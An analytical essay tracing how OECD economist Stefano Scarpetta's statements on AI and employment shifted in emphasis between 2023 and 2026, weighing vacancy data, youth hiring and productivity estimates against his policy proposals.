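Scarpetta's view of AI and jobs changed mainly in emphasis between 2023 and 2026. As employment director, he said firms seemed reluctant to replace workers with AI but that the potential to do so was large. As chief economist, he still rejects apocalyptic predictions and wants governments to help workers adapt. But he now also wants firms to use AI much more, which would test whether total employment holds up.

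### The 2023 launch

Scarpetta, as director for employment, wrote an editorial for the launch of the *Employment Outlook* in July 2023. According to Trends MENA's *OECD urges wealthy nations to prepare for ‘AI revolution’ impact*, he wrote that most of the firms using AI were large and still experimenting, and that many seemed reluctant to replace staff. But he added that "the potential for substitution remains significant", which raised fears of lower wages and job losses. He called for urgent action to ensure that employers used AI responsibly, and for training and social dialogue (talks between employers and workers or their unions).

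The Irish Times (2023) reported that Scarpetta was describing the limited impact of generative AI, but "generative" was probably the newspaper's interpretation, because nearly all the OECD's evidence predated ChatGPT. The story also confused risk of automation with exposure to AI when it described the 27% of jobs at highest risk of automation as skilled work in fields such as finance, medicine and law.

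Scarpetta presented the *Outlook* with Mathias Cormann, the OECD's Secretary-General. In their launch slides, *Artificial Intelligence and the Labour Market* (2023), they reported little evidence of significant employment effects "so far" and then warned of risks to employment. Cormann told reporters that whether AI's benefits outweighed its risks would "depend on the policy actions we take", according to BusinessLIVE's *OECD says AI ‘revolution’ likely to disrupt labour markets* (2023).

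Two months later, Scarpetta gave a shorter version to Italy's culture ministry, in slides titled *Intelligenza Artificiale e Lavoro* ("Artificial Intelligence and Work") (Scarpetta, 2023). He wrote that the risk of automation exists "and could increase", a reasonable addition because the risk scores reflected the technology of 2021. He also wrote that there was no evidence so far of significant negative effects on total employment. The chart under that heading was weak support, because it showed only what employers in manufacturing and finance had said about their own firms.

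### The Economic Outlook of June 2026

The OECD's June 2026 *Economic Outlook*, published two months after Scarpetta became chief economist, found "no signs of widespread labour displacement" from firms' use of AI "at the industry level" (OECD, 2026). This finding is in a chapter whose principal authors were Catherine MacLeod, Álvaro Pina and Ben Westmore. Scarpetta was one of five people who supervised the whole report.

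Scarpetta's signed editorial is mostly about the conflict in the Middle East and energy prices. He mentions AI only as a source of investment, and expects unemployment to rise only if the energy crisis lasts a long time. In his launch speech (OECD, 2026), Cormann called AI investment "a significant engine of growth" and did not discuss job losses.

The chapter's main evidence is data on job vacancies. Over the year to April 2026, vacancies rose more in the industries most exposed to AI than in other industries in most countries with data, though the United States was "a notable exception". The exposed industries were information technology, finance and insurance, real estate, professional and technical services, and the management of companies. The chapter also cites other OECD work that found no evidence of firms replacing workers with AI and identified a shortage of digital skills as a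 barrier to adopting it.

Vacancies are a useful early sign of what employers want, but a fall in junior hiring may not show up in figures for whole industries. Suppose consultancies advertise 40 junior and 60 senior jobs one year, then 20 junior and 90 senior jobs the next. Total vacancies have risen by 10%, although junior vacancies have halved. The AI boom may also have created vacancies in information technology for people to build AI systems, even if other firms were hiring fewer people because they used those systems.

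The chapter reports that the employment rate of 15- to 24-year-olds fell across the OECD while that of 55- to 64-year-olds rose, but it does not attribute either change to AI. Lichtenberg's Fortune article, *OECD warns of ‘scarring effects,’ recession scenarios* (2026), summed up the chapter's finding as "AI is not killing jobs", but added that unemployment among 20- to 30-year-olds in AI-exposed work had risen by about 3 percentage points in 2025. The OECD's wording is narrower than that summary because it allows for job losses within an industry or among one age group.

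Cormann has gone further than Scarpetta in playing down the danger. At the launch of the 2026 *Employment Outlook* in July, he said there was no evidence so far that AI was significantly reducing demand for workers (Vazquez, 2026, *IA aún no desplaza masivamente a los trabajadores*). Unemployment in OECD countries averaged 4.9%, just above the record low of 4.8%. In September he wrote that fear of mass unemployment dominated the headlines but the data did not support it, according to the Russian news agency RIA Novosti. He thought AI played only a limited part in young people's difficulty finding work.

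The OECD's December survey brief, which found a larger risk for early-career workers, doesn't necessarily contradict Scarpetta. AI could threaten young workers more than older ones and still explain only a little of youth unemployment.

### Scarpetta's statements in late 2026

Scarpetta was more direct about AI in an interview at an OECD forum on productivity in Costa Rica. In El Financiero's *Economista jefe de la OCDE*, published on 8 October 2026, the interviewer describes him as optimistic and far from apocalyptic, but aware that AI could worsen the world's inequalities. Scarpetta said people must always review whether the technology "is good or not for us, the humans".

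The contrast with the International Monetary Fund that month was mostly in tone. Wee (2026) reported in *El FMI advirtió que la IA podría alterar el 40%* that the fund's head, Kristalina Georgieva, warned of a "slow-moving tsunami" that would hit labour markets, tax systems and education. The 40% in the headline is the share of the world's jobs that AI could alter, not the share it is expected to eliminate.

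On 4 December, Scarpetta presented the OECD's next *Economic Outlook*. He said AI could add 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade, according to *Ocse*, a report by the Italian news agency Radiocor. But that would require many more firms to use it well. More than 65% of people in OECD countries use AI in everyday life, while intensive use at work is much rarer.

Scarpetta attributed slow adoption mainly to distrust of the technology, firms' lack of skills and infrastructure, and uncertain economic benefits. He said fears of job losses added to the hesitation. He wanted governments to fill gaps in the law, make it easier for new firms to compete, widen access to digital and energy infrastructure, and give firms incentives to adopt AI and reorganise. He also wanted them to invest in skills and support workers whose tasks AI may transform. He said AI's success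 should be judged by productivity and living standards, not by how much is invested in it.

The *Outlook* again found no evidence that AI had reduced overall employment, and advised governments to be ready to help workers change jobs, according to Xinhua's *Global economic growth projected at 3.2 pct in 2026* (2026).

### How strong is his case?

Taken together, Scarpetta's statements suggest four claims:

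1. AI changes the tasks in a job more often than it removes the job. He has not put it quite this way, but it fits his talk of workers whose tasks AI may transform.
2. Firms have not so far replaced staff on a large scale.
3. The main danger is that some workers will be left behind.
4. Training, consultation of workers and rules can make the outcome better.

Changing the tasks in a job can also lead to job losses. If ten insurance clerks each do their work in 20% less time, eight can do what ten did before. Whether the other two keep their jobs depends on whether the insurer has more work for them.

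The productivity gains Scarpetta expects look small enough across a whole economy for growing demand to absorb. An extra 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points of growth a year would raise output per worker by about 2 to 6% over ten years. In his June speech, Cormann put potential growth in GDP per person at 1.4% a year, down from about 2.2% in 2000. Adding 0.6 points would bring it to 2%, still below the rate of 2000, when OECD countries did not have mass unemployment. But this conclusion depends on the productivity estimate being roughly right, and an average is little guide to what will happen to clerks or translators.

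There is good evidence that firms have not laid off staff on a large scale to replace them with generative AI, but weaker evidence that they have not used it in place of new hires. Firms may be reluctant to replace existing staff, as Scarpetta wrote in 2023, and still hire fewer people, as the Danish and US payroll studies found.

In his 2023 slides, Scarpetta identifies some workers who might be left behind. Low-skilled, temporary and self-employed workers, and people in highly automatable jobs, took part in training less than others. Six in ten adults lacked basic computer skills. In Italy, only 60% of firms with ten or more employees offered continuing training, compared with an OECD average of 75%.

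More training would do less for young graduates than for the workers Scarpetta had in mind in 2023, unless it came with a job. A warehouse worker who has never used a spreadsheet may well benefit from a course, but a 23-year-old programmer has just finished years of education and lacks experience. People mostly gain that experience in junior jobs, which some firms may no longer be filling.

The evidence for his policies is even weaker. In the OECD's 2022 survey, workers whose employers had consulted them about AI were more positive about its effects on their performance and mental health. But this may be because employers that consult their staff also treat them better in other ways. The comparison also covers only people working with AI, so it cannot show whether consultation prevents job losses.

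In his 2023 slides, Scarpetta listed laws on data protection, discrimination and workplace safety, and called for clear responsibility when AI causes harm. Such rules are similarly limited, since they can stop an employer from using a biased hiring system but not from needing fewer people. They could still affect jobs indirectly if they make workers and firms more willing to use AI.

### What if AI becomes far more capable?

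Intensive use of AI at work was still rare in December 2026. Xinhua reported that fewer than 10% of people used it every day and that most firms that had adopted it had not reorganised their work around it. The lack of widespread job losses is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if most firms redesigned their work around much better systems.

The December *Outlook* discusses AI agents, which can act on their own using the accounts and systems people connect them to, according to 冯 (2026), in *全球经济面临哪些AI风险？* ("What AI risks does the global economy face?"). Agents make it easier to hand over whole tasks. In the US payroll study, employment among young people fell where AI was used this way, so the decline could spread to more occupations.

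According to Wealth Professional, the OECD's 2026 working paper on AI exposure notes that job displacement depends on the cost of adoption, firms' ability to reorganise, regulation and social choice, as well as on what AI can do.

But some of these obstacles may only delay job losses. Costs can fall and firms can learn to reorganise, and Scarpetta wants governments to speed this up. If they succeed, slow adoption will protect fewer jobs.

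Scarpetta does not rule out that more capable AI will replace many workers. In 2023 he called AI's potential to replace workers significant, and in 2026 he called for continual review. 冯 reported that he also said in December that AI developers and public authorities should work together more closely, because the developers know best what their models can do. He was talking about managing AI's risks in general, but early knowledge of what new models can do would also help governments prepare for changes in work.

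Review can protect workers only if it detects changes early. Total employment and industry vacancies are poor measures for this, because they can hide a fall in junior hiring like the one in Denmark. Monthly payroll data by age and occupation would give governments much earlier warning.

### What changed between 2023 and 2026

Scarpetta has consistently treated AI as both an opportunity and a risk, and has asked governments to invest in skills and build trust in the technology. In 2023 he presented workers' fear of losing their jobs as a separate finding, while in December 2026 he mentioned such fears as one reason for slow adoption. Radiocor's short account of his December remarks includes competition, infrastructure and incentives for firms, but not social dialogue, which had its own slide in 2023.

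His new post probably explains much of this change in emphasis. An employment director advises governments mainly on workers, while a chief economist has to explain where growth will come from. The change is therefore not good evidence that he has become less worried about job losses.
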